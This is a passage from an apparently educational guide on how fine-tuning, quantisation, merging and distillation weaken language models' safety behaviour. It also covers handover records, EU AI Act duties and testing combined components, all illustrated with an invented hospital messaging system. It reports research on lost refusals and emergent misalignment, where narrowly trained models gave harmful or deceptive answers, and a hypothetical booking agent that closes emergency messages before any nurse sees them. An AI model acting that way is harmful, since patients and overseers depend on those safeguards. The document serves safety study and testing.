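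| What the receiving team needs | Model card | System card | Development interface agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The template asks for it | Names the release, though the service may change later | The companies track versions as part of the project |
| Configuration tested | Gives the test data and measures, but seldom the prompt and filters | Describes the supplier's configuration, not the customer's | Says who tests what; the details are in other documents |
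| Assumptions | Covers intended and unsuitable uses | Covers the supplier's own products best | The companies exchange them as safety requirements |
| Known failures | Has room for warnings, which authors may leave vague | Often describes them at length | Requires the supplier to report safety problems |
| Permitted changes | No standard entry | No standard entry | The companies review changes jointly |
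| Who must be told | A contact address for questions | Usually nobody | Names people on both sides |

Both kinds of card are written for the general public, so they can't include the name of the hospital's head of IT or a commitment to give her a month's notice. They could include permitted changes, but the usual formats don't require them. The cards are also often incomplete. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research that found missing information and a lack of detail in published model cards.

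ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faulty electronics and software, and its interface agreement has no standard entries for training data, error rates in different groups of people, or bad answers that a model gives when nothing is broken. The agreement also depends on two companies negotiating, but the supplier of a base model may have many thousands of customers, most of whom accept its standard terms. The hospital and its software firm can negotiate, so their agreement could name contacts, as the car industry's does, and include the kind of test results found in a model card.

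### A record for the hospital's model

The software firm might hand over its fine-tuned model with the following record. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Reply model 2.3, built on the supplier's release of 12 May 2026 and compressed on 3 August. The digital fingerprint of the file is attached. |
| Configuration tested | Prompt version 14, guideline search on, emergency filter 5.1 in front. The firm tested 1,200 messages in English. |
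| Assumptions | The filter removes possible emergencies. A nurse reads the patient's message and the draft before sending anything. |
| Known failures | The training messages contain almost no emergencies. With the filter off, the model gave reassuring replies to six of nine emergency messages. |
| Permitted changes | The hospital may edit the greeting and signature. Any other change to the prompt, filter, languages or approval step requires a new test. |
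| Who must be told | The firm tells the head of IT 30 days before any change to the model. The hospital tells the firm's safety engineer before changing the filter or admitting new groups of patients. Each reports a missed emergency within one working day. |

The entry on known failures is the most important. Somebody had to switch the filter off to complete it, because the filter hides this problem from ordinary tests. Nine messages are too few to estimate the failure rate well; with six failures, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 92%. But even if the rate is only 30%, the hospital can't rely on the model when the filter misses something.

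The third entry should go straight into the hospital's register of assumptions, because only the hospital can check whether a nurse reads every message as the firm requires.

### Duties along the supply chain in EU law

The EU's AI Act (2024) makes some of this exchange a legal duty. It puts most duties on the *provider*, broadly the organisation that develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI for sorting emergency patients by urgency and AI in certain products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices.

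Article 25 lists three ways in which another organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on one that is already on the market. It can modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, if the change is a "substantial modification", a legal term for certain changes that the original assessment did not plan for. Or it can give a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it so. For example, if the hospital bought an assistant that the firm sold only for drafting routine replies, then used it to decide which emergency patients to see first, the hospital could become the provider even without changing any code.

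The original provider must then cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A provider can therefore limit its obligations with a sentence in its terms of use, and a customer should check for one before planning to use the system for a new purpose.

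Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools, services or components. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its legal duties. The law exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a *general-purpose AI model*, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The article doesn't explicitly require the agreement to cover known failures or notice of updates, so the parties have to add these themselves.

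Article 53 applies to suppliers of general-purpose models, whether or not the final product is high-risk. They must give companies that intend to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, and keep that information up to date. An annex to the Act sets out the minimum:

- what tasks the model is for, and what kinds of system it can become part of
- the rules on acceptable use, and the licence
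- the release date, and how the supplier distributes the model
- the model's structure and size, and the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the software, tools and instructions that integration requires
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the supplier selected it

The annex doesn't mention test results or known failures. A supplier that knows of a serious weakness could hardly claim to have explained the model's limitations without disclosing it, but a company that only fills in the list may leave it out. The duty to inform other companies also doesn't apply to most open-source models. The information goes to the firm that builds the product, so the hospital may see none of it unless that firm passes it on.

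Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that amendments have moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Article 25 is in the same chapter as those duties, so a hospital that signs a three-year contract in October 2026 will probably need Article 25's terms before the contract ends.

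### Whether a compute threshold catches the changes that matter

The Act doesn't specify how much a firm can alter a general-purpose model before it becomes a provider itself. The European Commission suggests a threshold in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which don't bind the courts. As a rule of thumb, a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the firm can't find out how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of the amount at which the Commission generally presumes that a model is general-purpose.

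The hospital's software firm comes nowhere near this limit. Suppose the base model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The firm has 50,000 old messages with their replies, at 400 tokens each, and trains on the whole collection three times:

50,000 × 400 × 3 = 60 million tokens

For a model of fixed size, the computing power needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The firm therefore uses about one part in 250,000 of the original computing power, and would have to do more than 80,000 times as much training to reach the one-third threshold. Yet this small amount of training taught the model to send calm replies to everyone. Compression may involve no training, and a new prompt never does, so those changes would also stay below the threshold however much they altered the model's behaviour.

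The threshold may still suit its legal purpose. A small firm that adapts a model to one trade shouldn't have to document it as if it had built the whole model, and computing power is easier to measure than a change in behaviour. But it would be a mistake to treat the threshold as a test of safety. Article 25 can apply to a small modification of a high-risk system because it doesn't depend on computing power. But a firm that fine-tunes a model for an ordinary product may fall under neither rule, and its customers then depend on whatever record they can persuade it to write.

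### Unforeseen uses and trade secrets

A supplier can write a handover record without predicting everything its customers will do. Suppliers object that they can't make such predictions, and interviews by Widder and Nafus support them to some extent. Engineers who worked on general tools saw almost endless possible uses, while those closer to the final product saw fewer and felt more in control. But the record only has to list what the supplier tested and what it left out. A supplier can write "We have not tested this model on messages from patients" in a minute, without knowing anything about hospitals. The software firm, which does know about hospitals, can then run that test.

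Confidentiality is a more serious difficulty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives it as the most likely reason companies in a supply chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves. Articles 25 and 53 of the AI Act protect trade secrets. Some secrecy also protects users, because publishing a list of messages that get past a filter would help people evade it. But most of the six items, such as the version number, a contact and the list of permitted changes, reveal little about how a component works. For the rest, the supplier can describe the kind of failure without giving the exact messages, share details under a confidentiality agreement, or let the customer run its own tests.

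A supplier may also stay silent because a list of failures could lose it a sale or help a claimant in court. One developer told Gao and colleagues that disclaimers were a way to avoid responsibility for possible failures. How much a supplier discloses also depends on the customer's bargaining power. Nahar and colleagues found that model teams that could hire their own data providers and set expectations were noticeably more satisfied than those that had to accept what others gave them. A single hospital has little influence over a large model supplier, but hospitals that buy together might have more. Otherwise, the hospital can insist on a record from the software firm and make the firm responsible for testing whatever the supplier won't explain.

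*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives two other reasons why users don't hear about risks, and disclosure wouldn't remove either. A company in the chain may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies interact, as the hospital's six-minute delay did. Even if the makers of the filter and the queue each stated their own figure honestly, somebody at the hospital would still have to add them up.

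## Testing a model again after fine-tuning or compression

The software firm in the hospital example fine-tuned a supplier's model and then compressed it. Both steps change the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and either step can weaken safe behaviour that the supplier trained and tested. Researchers have measured this many times, mostly on small models that anyone can download. Their results range from no effect to the loss of most refusals, and a team can't predict the result from the type of change alone.

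### How safe behaviour gets into the weights

A language model first learns to predict text, including much that a company would not want to show its customers. The supplier then trains it on examples of good answers and on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for poison, the training adjusts the model's weights to make refusals more likely after similar requests. The same process can teach a model to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

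Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the new examples more likely. If those examples contain no dangerous requests, a model that has become worse at refusing scores as well on them, so the training does not correct the problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations of why a little fine-tuning can be enough to weaken safety. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, and its effect may depend on a small share of the weights. Some repair methods rely on safety having its own region of the model, but this is disputed. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which changes that affect safety could not be cleanly separated from changes that affect ability.

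### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Research on this problem started with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi and colleagues. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent the models harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. Training with larger steps or smaller batches generally made the models even less safe, so settings that look purely technical can affect safety.

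Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four newer models, of 3 to 8 billion weights, on up to five kinds of harmless data. They measured the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests before and after one pass of training. The rate fell in 15 of 16 cases. Training on maths problems changed it by between zero and 5.6 points, while training on the Dolly dataset lowered it by 26 to 44 points in every model. Training on computer code reduced Llama-3.2-3B's refusals from 78.1% to 13.6% but left Qwen3-4B's almost unchanged, so a team can't infer the damage from the data alone. Each result comes from a single training run, and repeating the runs might change the smaller differences.

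In a case study close to the hospital's situation, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A firm that tested only medical knowledge would have missed this drop, because the model kept its score on medical exam questions.

Other comparisons of medical models give mixed results. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), an UltraMedical version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses 61.2% of the time, against 1.6% for the original, but another medical version did so only 4.8% of the time. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), however, found that medical training consistently improved safety in the UltraMedical family and worsened it in three others. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test,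 medical versions of two Qwen3 models scored lower than the originals, at 4.50 against 5.60 for the smaller model and 4.85 against 6.40 for the larger. A good result from somebody else's medical test is therefore weak evidence that a model will be safe in a hospital's own use.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The researchers trained four models on five harmless datasets, using four combinations of settings, and tested the models with 1,840 unsafe questions after each pass through the data. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then improved. After five passes, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as at the start, Qwen3-4B was safer, and the smallest model was less safe on average.

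Part of the disagreement may come from when the researchers stopped training. Qi's and Seth's groups both tested after one pass through the training data, roughly when the Canadian group saw its worst results. But this can't explain all of it, because in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) longer training on maths and code gradually made models less safe.

The groups also measured different things. Seth's group counted refusals, while the Canadian group mainly counted harmful answers, and some replies are neither refusals nor harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had trained some models on multiple-choice questions. Some of these models answered dangerous questions with a single letter, and the automated judge labeled many of those replies unsafe. Testers should therefore read a sample of the replies before trusting a score.

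### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the new examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after training on code with security flaws, sometimes gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that such answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions, but only 6% of responses to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. One explanation is that the model infers from the code what sort of author to imitate, and flawed code written for teaching doesn't suggest a malicious author.

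Later studies have reproduced the effect in some cases but not others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared the effects of training 12 open models on secure and insecure code. The insecure code made only two of them, both very large, consistently worse across repeated training runs. Llama-3.3-70B was not one of the two, so the choice of training data seems to matter a great deal.

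Small details of the data can also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples at first appeared to cure misaligned models almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the misalignment rate shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers. It also argues that a single rate hides which behaviours have changed, and measures eight behaviours separately.

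The software firm should therefore include some questions outside its own subject in the retest. If the old messages include careless replies to patients, the model may learn other things from them besides carelessness.

### Storing weights at lower precision

*Quantisation* compresses a model by rounding its weights. In a typical 4-bit version, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its original size. The rounded model usually answers ordinary questions nearly as well as the original, so teams may test nothing else.

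Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst was a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its answers became more similar to the reference answers. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Four milder formats, one of them also 4-bit, changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.7 points. Kadadekar worked alone and used AI models as judges, but a second judge overturned none of the dangerous cases.

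Comparisons can be misleading if the tests allow different amounts of randomness in a model's replies. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 0.3% of requests at normal settings, and to 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ rounding. But the second test used more randomness in the model's choice of words. At that same setting, the original model already gave harmful replies to 29.8% of requests, so rounding added about 13 percentage points. The 8-bit version was also worse than the original, at 39.1%.

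The most careful measurement is in Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). Kaya registered the main tests in advance and gave identical requests to the original and rounded versions of three models. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 34.8% of 400 manipulative requests, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had become more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

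Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction, but only in a harder test that supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. The automated judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit version's. Hand labels suggested a larger rise of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6.0 to 33.4). The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test. The 8-bit versions of all three models kept the originals' overall rates.

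Kaya also made artificial rounding errors of the same size by shuffling the real ones, and on average these had almost no effect. The particular pattern of rounding therefore matters more than the number of bits. This may help explain why Llama-3.2-3B under AWQ refused 22.7 points less often in Kadadekar's test but showed no such loss in Kaya's, though the two tests also used different requests. A firm can't rely on a published score for "the 4-bit version" unless it uses the same file that was tested, and even then the test requests may differ from its own.

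### Merging models

Engineers can combine several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, or by adding together the changes from each round of training. This takes little compute because it needs no new training, but it produces a model that nobody has tested.

There is less evidence on merging models than on fine-tuning or rounding. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that ten models, each merged from two specialised Llama-2 models, still complied with almost none of a standard set of plainly harmful requests. In contrast, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a decline when researchers merged safety-trained models with the raw models they came from, a technique for making a model's confidence more accurate. Scores for avoiding toxic text fell as the raw model's share grew, and settled at the raw models' own level of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores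 on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly moved.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that merging a safety-trained model with its raw version adds no new risk to the public, since anyone can already download the raw model. That argument doesn't apply to a hospital that tested the safety-trained version and receives the merged one. *AlignMerge* (2025) gives examples in which simple averaging produced a model that leaked technical hints in reply to harmful requests and did worse on ordinary tasks, though the examples can't show how often this happens. Merging models with similar safety training may do little harm, but the team still has to check.

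### Training a small model on a large one's outputs

In *distillation*, engineers train a small model, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger model, called the teacher. The student may learn the teacher's skills without its safeguards, because the teacher's answers to ordinary questions include few refusals.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took three student models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests and trained each on the Dolly dataset with a larger teacher from its own family (Llama, Gemma or Qwen). They trained each student with and without the special markers that normally show a chat model where the user's words end and the reply begins, and found that the result depended on this formatting. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that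 the students answered.

| Student and test | Before | After, without markers | After, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, JailbreakBench | 7.3% | 6.0% | 8.8% |

Leaving out the markers partly protected safety, but the students then gained less in ordinary usefulness. Some results didn't change. Gemma, for instance, still answered no harmful requests on a fourth test after distillation without markers. The teacher may also have caused less of the damage than it appears from the table, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with markers and no teacher, did about as much damage to Gemma on SORRY-Bench (53.2%) and to Qwen on HarmBench (31.9%).

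Companies also distil models to transfer their reasoning ability to smaller ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave its large R1 model a separate stage of safety training, but according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) there is no record of such a stage for the smaller models trained on R1's outputs. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled R1 model was less safe in every test than the model it started from. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found a small loss. The distilled models identified risky content 2.17% less accurately than their starting models, which scored 76.17%. Further safety training raised the distilled models' score to 83.12%.

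Inspecting a teacher model's outputs may not reveal everything a student model will learn from them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Its experiments used open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so they can't show what caused the effect in the OpenAI models where it was most reliable.

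### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the new training data. In the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples to the data lowered the rate to 21.8%. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. The method reversed less than half of the increase, and going from 250 to 1,000 examples didn't help.

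A team can also restrict how the weights move during fine-tuning, for instance by blocking changes that would undo the safety training, or repair the model afterward. One repair, which takes seconds, adds back the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and the model it started from. Another, called *unlearning*, trains the model further against a list of harmful content. Seth and colleagues compared all three methods on the same tests. The table shows average refusal rates.

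| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Quick repair | Restricted training | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

These are among the best results in the study. When Seth and colleagues tried other methods of restricted training on different model families, at least seven barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Restricted training also takes hours, and only whoever controls the fine-tuning can use it, so the hospital couldn't apply it to a model it had already bought. The protection may not last, since *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* found that existing methods of this type only delayed the loss of safety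 as training continued.

The methods' effects on ability vary widely. The best restricted method scored 8.9 points higher on maths and 10.1 points higher on law than ordinary fine-tuning, while a repair method called SCRUB reduced the maths score to zero. High refusal rates may also make a model less useful, since a model that refused every request would score 100% in the table. The hospital needs an assistant that will discuss painkillers, so it needs to count unnecessary refusals too.

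An improved average can also hide the failure that matters most. In another case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on a set of fair-lending prompts, the share of answers that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. After repair, the general refusal rate reached 97.5%, higher than at the start, while the share of biased justifications was still 83.3%. The fair-lending percentages would fit a test of only 24 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes a training method that limits how often a model may get worse on individual safety examples, instead of controlling only the average.

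Chen and colleagues repair compressed models by adjusting only the weights that seem most important for safety. They report that this brings a rounded model back to about its original safety with little loss of usefulness. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) says that merging can also serve as a repair, and recommends testing merged models for safety as well as ability.

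Whichever remedy it chooses, the team has to run the safety tests on the exact file it will deploy. If the firm repairs its model and then compresses it, a test between the two steps covers a version that nurses won't use. Testing every compressed version takes time, and Kadadekar tried to reduce the work with a quick check of how each model words its refusals. The check sent all ten of the most worrying versions for full testing and classed 23 of the 45 versions as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned it on those same versions, so other teams would have to recalibrate it and could still miss a dangerous one.

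### How many emergency messages the hospital needs

Standard safety tests would be of little use for checking the hospital's own safety property, because a message about chest pain isn't a harmful request. The hospital needs a test made from emergency messages.

Suppose the software firm tries to fix the gap described in its handover record by adding emergency messages to the training data. The model learns to mark a possible emergency instead of drafting a calm reply, which provides a second check behind the filter. With the filter off, this version misses 1% of emergencies. The firm then compresses the model and wants to know whether the miss rate has risen to 2%.

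If the firm tests each version on a separate sample, the number of messages it needs per version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old miss rate, 0.01, and p₂ is the new one, 0.02. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it has really happened. The calculation is:

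n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The firm would need about 4,600 emergency messages in total. With only 300 for each version, it would notice the doubling less than one time in five.

It can do better by running both versions on the same messages. The usual method, *McNemar's test*, uses only the messages where the results differ, because those that both versions catch or both miss give no information about the difference between them. If compression had no overall effect, each version should catch about half of the messages where they differ. In Kaya's comparison, the two versions gave different results on 67 of the 400 manipulative requests, and only the original model had complied in 54 of those, far from an even split.

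The number of messages now depends on D, the share on which the two versions differ:

n ≈ 7.84 × D ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

| What the compressed version misses | D | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the old version missed, and as many again | 1% | About 800 |
| Half of what the old version missed, and other messages | 2% | About 1,600 |
| Messages unrelated to the old version's misses | 3% | About 2,300 |

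Even in the last case, the firm needs one set of 2,300 messages instead of two. It shouldn't count on the first case, because small changes to the weights can change individual results in both directions. In one test, Kaya's 8-bit versions were labeled differently from the original on 3% to 10% of requests, although the overall rates stayed about the same. For the same reason, one newly missed emergency doesn't prove that compression made the model worse, though a clinician should still review it.

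A model can score perfectly on a small test and still miss emergencies in use. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing none of 300 messages. Zero misses in 300 messages therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1%. If the hospital received ten emergency messages a day, a model with a miss rate just under 1% could miss about one every ten days, and that patient would then depend on the filter.

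These calculations assume that the messages are independent and resemble what patients send. If clinicians produced 2,300 messages by rewording 50 cases, a model that failed on one wording of a case would probably fail on many others, so the test would be much less informative than its size suggests. If a hospital can collect only 300 good messages, they are still worth using. With 300 for each version, the firm could expect to detect a rise from 1% to 5%, and many of the losses researchers have measured after fine-tuning or compression were far larger.

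## Testing the components together

The software firm has now retested its compressed model, and the filter's maker has tested the filter. Suppose both companies are satisfied, and the hospital's IT department connects the model and filter to the guideline search and the message queue. The department has good test results for each part but none for the system that patients will use. It may be able to use these results to draw a conclusion about the whole system, but only if it knows how the parts affect one another.

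### Safe alone, unsafe together

Suppose the hospital adds a booking agent that offers a patient an appointment and then closes the patient's message. The booking agent acts on a clerk's instructions and never reads messages. The drafting assistant reads messages but can't close them, so each draft waits for a nurse. Neither system can handle a message without a person. Then, to save the clerk's time, the IT department lets the assistant instruct the booking agent directly. Together, the two systems can now offer a man with chest pain an appointment next Tuesday and close his message before any nurse has seen it.

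*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that this can happen even if each agent really is safe on its own. It describes an agent as a set of capabilities, with rules for what those capabilities make possible together. To find everything an agent could ever do, one applies every rule whose conditions the agent meets, adds the resulting capabilities, and repeats until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if the final set contains nothing from a list of forbidden capabilities.

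The proof needs only three capabilities, *a*, *b* and *c*, and one rule: *a* and *b* together give *c*. Only *c* is forbidden.

- An agent with *a* alone can't use the rule because it lacks *b*. It never reaches *c*, so it is safe.
- An agent with *b* alone lacks *a*, so it is safe too.
- A system containing both agents has *a* and *b*. The rule applies, the system reaches *c*, and it is unsafe.

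One counterexample refutes the claim that safe agents always combine into a safe system, so the hospital can't guarantee that the whole system is safe by checking each part alone. But the proof doesn't show that combinations often fail, and it concerns anything the agents could do, however unlikely. Spera calls the counterexample intentionally minimal and acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how people combine permissions to gain powers they shouldn't have.

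Spera also claims that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design", which seems too strong. The hospital could remove the danger by changing one component, so that the booking agent accepts instructions only from a clerk's account. But the IT department wouldn't know it needed this change if it looked at the booking agent alone.

Checking agents separately would be enough if every rule needed only one capability, because two agents together could then reach nothing that one of them couldn't already reach alone. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used multiple tools, and found rules that need several capabilities in 42.6% of them. Most of these rules are presumably harmless, like needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary, but the study didn't count how many led to anything dangerous.

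If a team knows the rules, it can check a proposed combination quickly by pooling the capabilities and running the same procedure once. Spera says it is computationally hard to decide whether a set is *minimally* unsafe, meaning that removing any one capability would make it safe. That looks like a mistake, since a team could run the procedure on the whole set and then once with each capability removed. The hard part is writing down the rules. The hospital's list will lack the rule about closing emergency messages unless somebody thinks of it, perhaps while drawing an STPA diagram.

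In *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento had already shown something similar for fairness. Classifiers that are each fair in isolation can produce an unfair system when combined. For example, an employer and a seller of baby products might each choose fairly whom to show their advertisements. If the seller always outbids the employer for new parents, those parents will see fewer job advertisements than other people. Dwork and Ilvento also showed that a careful designer can sometimes build a fair system from components that look unfair.

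*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) also states that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe in a group. Its main result is that no algorithm can predict, for every possible agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. In one example, an agent runs a harmless program and starts a dangerous one only if the first finishes. Predicting the danger would require a general method for telling whether programs finish, and none exists. With limits on memory and running time, prediction is possible in principle but may take impractically long. These results don't prevent the hospital from drawing conclusions about one particular system with a few fixed tools.

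### Matching guarantees to assumptions

Computer scientists have had a way to draw such conclusions since the early 1980s, called *assume–guarantee reasoning*. Its basic rule is:

- If A holds, component 1 guarantees B.
- If B holds, component 2 guarantees C.
- Therefore, if A holds, the two components together guarantee C.

Suppose the hospital has sped up its system. The filter now flags an emergency within 30 seconds of receiving the whole message, and the queue displays it within 60 seconds of the flag. A nurse on duty opens it within three minutes of seeing it. These times add up to four and a half minutes, so a nurse opens any emergency the filter flags within the five-minute limit. This holds only if the whole message reaches the filter and a nurse is on duty. No component guarantees either condition, so both belong in the hospital's register of assumptions.

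The rule would have exposed the original six-minute delay, because the filter's two minutes and the queue's four add up to more than five. It would also have flagged the booking agent, which is safe if a clerk has approved each instruction. The drafting assistant doesn't guarantee that approval, so the IT department couldn't use the rule to conclude that the pair is safe. Spera points out that the method only checks a fixed system against properties chosen in advance. If someone adds a tool later, the team has to redo the argument.

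When components' guarantees rest on circular assumptions, the components can fail together without breaking any guarantee. Suppose the filter is guaranteed to send its results on time as long as the queue accepts them on time, and the queue is guaranteed to accept them on time as long as the filter sends them on time. If both stall together, neither guarantee is broken, because each one's assumption is false.

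Engineers can often repair such a circle by ordering the promises in time. Suppose both components start on time, and each guarantees to be on time in the next second if the other has been on time so far. Then both are on time in the first second, so they are also on time in the next, and so on. This argument works for promises that something will never happen, such as a missed deadline, but not for promises that something will eventually happen. For example, if two people each promise to reply once the other has replied, both can wait forever.

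Learned components rarely fit the rule exactly, because their guarantees are usually rates measured on a test set. If five components must all work and each fails on 1% of messages, the system fails on 1% if they all fail on the same messages, 5% if no two fail on the same message, and otherwise somewhere in between. Nobody can state precisely what it means for patients to write "roughly as the people in the test set did", so nobody can prove that one component's output meets the next one's assumption. Putting a filter in front of a model also changes which messages depend on the model.

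### Emergencies that both checks miss

The compressed model now marks possible emergencies, as a second check behind the filter. Suppose it misses 2% of emergencies when it works alone. The filter misses 5% of the hospital's emergencies, which is worse than the 1% in its maker's test set. If the errors are independent, the number that both miss out of 100,000 is:

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 100

But the errors may not be independent. The model misses 2,000 of the 100,000, and the result depends on how many of those 2,000 the filter also misses. The last column of the table assumes ten emergency messages a day.

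| Share of the model's misses that the filter also misses | Emergencies both miss, of 100,000 | Model's miss rate on emergencies the filter lets through | Emergencies both miss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 100 | 2% | About 4 |
| 40% | 800 | 16% | About 29 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 40% | 73 |

In every row the model misses 2% of all emergencies and the filter misses 5%, so the hospital can't tell from separate tests which row it is in. The third column shows why the model's own score can mislead. The firm measured the 2% on a full mix of emergencies, but the model is the last automatic check only for the 5,000 that the filter missed, and those may be much harder to recognise. In the last row, a hospital that already had the model would catch no more emergencies by adding the filter.

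Shared gaps in training data can easily produce the 40% case. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 emergencies are in Polish, and that the filter's maker and the software firm both trained on the same English messages. The model misses 1,600 of the Polish emergencies and only 400 of the other 98,000. The filter misses 1,000 of the Polish ones, which is half, and 4,000 of the others. The totals are still 2,000 and 5,000. Even if the errors are independent within each language, the number that both miss is:

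- Polish: 1,600 × 0.5 = 800
- Other languages: 400 × (4,000 ÷ 98,000) ≈ 16

Two companies can also share a gap without sharing a dataset, for instance if they build on the same base model or use the same AI system to label their examples. And some messages are hard for any classifier. For example, a patient who writes that he has "felt a bit off since lunch" may be having a heart attack.

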